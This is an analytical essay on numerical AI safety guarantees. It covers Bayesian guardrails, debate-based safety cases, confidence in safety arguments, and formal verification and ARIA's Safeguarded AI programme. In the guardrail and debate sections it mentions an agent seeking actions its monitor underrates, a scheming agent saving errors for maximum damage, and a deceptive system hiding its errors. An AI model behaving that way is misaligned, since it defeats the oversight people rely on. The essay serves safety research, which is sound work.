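*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that examines each action before an AI agent takes it. The guardrail maintains many theories of how the world works and updates their probabilities as data arrive. The paper compares these theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the others may outvote the member who correctly predicts a disaster. It would be safer to block any action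 that even one plausible member considers too dangerous.

To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail lists them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. Let P* be the probability that the true theory had before any data arrived. If α is less than δ · P*, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays among those kept at all times, and

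Pr[harm, according to the true theory] ≤ the highest Pr[harm] according to any theory kept

The guardrail blocks an action when the right-hand side is above a threshold C.

A risk manager could make sense of C, the highest acceptable probability of harm from one action, and of δ, the chance that the whole guarantee fails. But developers can't look up P*, because they don't know which theory is true or whether it is on their list. Suppose they accept a δ of 5% and guess that P* is one in a million. They then need an α below 5 × 10⁻⁸. If P* is actually one in a billion, an α close to that limit guarantees nothing, and they can't discover this through any calculation inside the system.

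Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game in which an agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 turns, and a reward above a certain level causes an explosion. The game had 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so P* was 1/1,024 and the theorem could give a guarantee only when α was below about 0.001. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions but also little reward. It rarely intervened when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions. A developer who tuned α for good performance could easily choose a value outside the range that the theorem covers.

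The threshold C raises the same problem when it is applied to each interaction separately. Bengio and colleagues note that if every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 turns would be about 93%.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler version for data drawn independently from a fixed source. This version needs no α, but it holds only after some unspecified number of observations, so a user couldn't tell whether the guarantee had started to apply. In a realistic system, neural networks would have to estimate all these probabilities, and the agent might learn to find actions whose danger the networks underestimate. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems.

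### An error rate from debate

Another way to check a system more capable than its human judges is to have a second AI system argue against it. Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute use this idea in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

In one scenario, an AI agent does research for an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. During training, one AI system breaks an answer into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A judge that simulates human judgement decides the outcome, and the rewards should make honesty the best strategy. The company then lets the agent work for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, receives something like a research paper, and resets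 the data centre.

The safety case makes four main claims:

- Training has brought both systems close to their best strategies.
- With those strategies, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
- Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, which has nothing to do with the privacy budget.
- Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

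The last claim requires another number, Z, which Buhl and colleagues define as the smallest number of bad actions that could cause such an outcome. If the agent takes 100,000 actions in a run and ε is 0.1%, up to 100 of them could be bad. This guarantee is adequate if a disaster requires 1,000 bad actions but useless if it requires 50. A scheming agent could save its errors for the moments when they would do the most damage, so the safety case assumes that every error is as harmful as a skilled adversary could make it.

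The setting also has to be "low-stakes", meaning that a few decisions can do only a little damage. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost and k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining. With a perfect training objective, the system's total loss over T decisions, relative to an aligned system's, grows no faster than ρk√T. If ρ is £1,000, k is 100 and T is a million, the formula gives £100 million, or £100 per decision. But it leaves out a constant factor, so the real limit could be several times higher, and an executive can't use the figure as a budget.

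The company would hold n debates on the finished paper and accept it only if it passed them all. If each debate missed a false claim 10% of the time and the misses were independent, all three of three debates would miss it once in 1,000 times. But if the misses come from a bias in the judge, all three may miss it together. Someone who doesn't know why the debates fail therefore can't tell how much a larger n reduces the risk.

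Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can currently make a strong case this way. They have no reliable method for showing that the systems didn't hold back good strategies during training, and they leave the evidence for some steps blank. They also say it is hard to know what level of systematic human error would be low enough.

### Confidence in the argument

A proved probability of harm is separate from confidence in the proof's assumptions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sunshine and past records show that such forecasts are right 95% of the time, the 95% describes the forecasting, not the weather.

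Both numbers affect the risk. Suppose that a safety case limits harm to 10⁻⁶ per interaction and its readers are 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the probability of harm might be 10⁻³. The overall probability is then up to

0.95 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.05 × 10⁻³ ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵

A billion interactions would produce about 51,000 expected harms instead of 1,000, nearly all of them from the 5% chance that the argument fails. Tightening the proved limit to 10⁻⁹ would hardly change the total.

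High confidence in a safety case is hard to reach because the case has many parts. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of an argument about cyberattacks. The fragment claims that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. It has seven parts, and all of them must hold. If they are independent, confidence in each must be about 99.3% for confidence in the whole fragment to reach 95% (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With more ordinary figures, such as 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence, multiplying the confidences in all seven parts gave 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero.

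By the same arithmetic, 95% confidence in each of the four claims about debate would give only 81% for the whole argument, even without dividing those claims into smaller parts. Independent arguments can raise confidence. If a developer is 80% confident in each of two, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining arguments for this reason, although two arguments from the same team may share a mistake.

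The percentages come mostly from judgement. To make them more reproducible, Barrett and colleagues had several language models play a panel of experts and estimate them. Others can repeat this procedure and get similar answers, but the answers may still be wrong. Barrett and colleagues conclude that reliable numbers are hard to get, but that trying to produce them still improves the safety case by exposing its weakest points. They advise developers to present confidence levels to executives in pictures rather than text where possible.

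*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly. Safety engineers in established industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have mostly used theirs to justify a finished system. Developers who get a number just before release can use it to stop the deployment, but by then improving the design takes much more work.

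### Who would notice a mistake?

The proposals differ in who could interpret the parameters, who would choose them and how an error might come to light.

| Guarantee | Who could translate the number | Who would set it | What could reveal an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm bound from a world model | Someone who knows the number of interactions and the definition of harm | Ideally the public, through collective deliberation | Events that the model considers nearly impossible |
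| Certificate from random prompts | Someone who knows how real prompts differ from the test | The tester or vendor | Harm above the stated rate on new prompts |
| Quantilizer | Someone who knows how harmful the baseline is | The developer | Much more harm than the baseline and q allow |
| Bayesian guardrail | A risk manager for C and δ, possibly nobody for P* | The developer | More harm than the guardrail predicted |
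| Debate | Someone who can estimate how many bad actions cause a disaster | The AI company | Independent checks of answers, where these are possible |

People would discover most errors in the table by counting the harms they cause. This works when harms are small and frequent. A system with a limit of 10⁻⁶ per interaction that causes 5,000 independent harms in a billion interactions has almost certainly exceeded that limit. But if the limit is one disaster in 10,000 years, ten years without one are no evidence that the limit is right, and a disaster may be the first clear evidence that it is wrong. A deceptive system might also hide its errors, a problem that doesn't arise with an image classifier.

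NIST sets thresholds for encryption keys, but no expert body has done so for these parameters. Barrett and colleagues note that standards for car electronics and aircraft software define how much rigour each level of risk requires, and that the most advanced AI systems have no equivalent. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society deliberate about acceptable risk, and Ammann wants research on how groups with different preferences could do so. But people can't deliberate about a P* or an α until someone translates the options into events and frequencies.

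### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that strong guarantees about the physical world will be possible soon. A proof applies to symbols, and it covers the world only as well as the symbols describe it. The engineers who landed the Perseverance rover on Mars used formal verification on its software. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

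Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would mean simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says such proposals require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

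Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough. Finally, they note that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

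The second reply shows at most that an accurate model could exist, not that people could understand it or would have it before the dangerous system. A system can also do great harm by accident, without an accurate model. The reply about explicit assumptions is stronger, but explicit assumptions help only if someone competent reads them.

Some useful guarantees need much less modelling. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, and a commenter on Dickson's article objected that the article attacks a far more ambitious proposal. A machine that checks each order against a list of forbidden sequences doesn't need to simulate a human body. The list is then the parameter, and the guarantee doesn't cover a dangerous virus that isn't on it, but a biologist can at least read the list and notice what is missing.

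Dickson also points out that a customer can't tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them, let alone a chatbot on a company's servers. Ammann treats this as an open problem. Cryptographic methods might help, but they would have to link the proof to the running system.

### When proofs become cheap

In 2024, Dickson expected AI to help much more with proving theorems than with modelling the world or writing specifications. Events since then mostly fit this forecast. Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries covered a property that is fairly easy to state, and the main criticism was about what the theorems left out.

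The best-funded attempt to build guaranteed safe AI has also moved towards software. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, launched the programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

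In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so fast that specialised ones no longer seemed worth funding. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for specialised models to verification tools, and later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Ammann, who has since taken over as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

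In early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page described a £59 million programme with two parts, tools and applications. It was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme ends in 2027. It may well make AI safer to use, but its current projects mainly use AI to prove things about other software and don't attempt a general proof that an advanced AI system is aligned. Related work is at an earlier stage. For example, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a vision of agents that learn world models which software can formally analyse, where the error from simplifying each model can be measured.

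Defenders see easily produced proofs as a real advance. ARIA argues that a proof checker will be much harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is right about the theorem, but a system under pressure to produce proofs could still exploit a poor specification. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the proving, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people then have to examine carefully.

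Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates disagree. An official who can't read a formal definition of harm could look at an action that one definition permits and another forbids, and say which is right.

If a proof takes hours instead of years, a developer can produce separate proofs for a day, a month and a year of use, and for several sets of world models. The official could then see how quickly the guarantee weakens as the horizon grows or the assumptions loosen, which a single value of p doesn't show. Someone would still have to choose the models, and the results wouldn't account for any danger that all of them omit.
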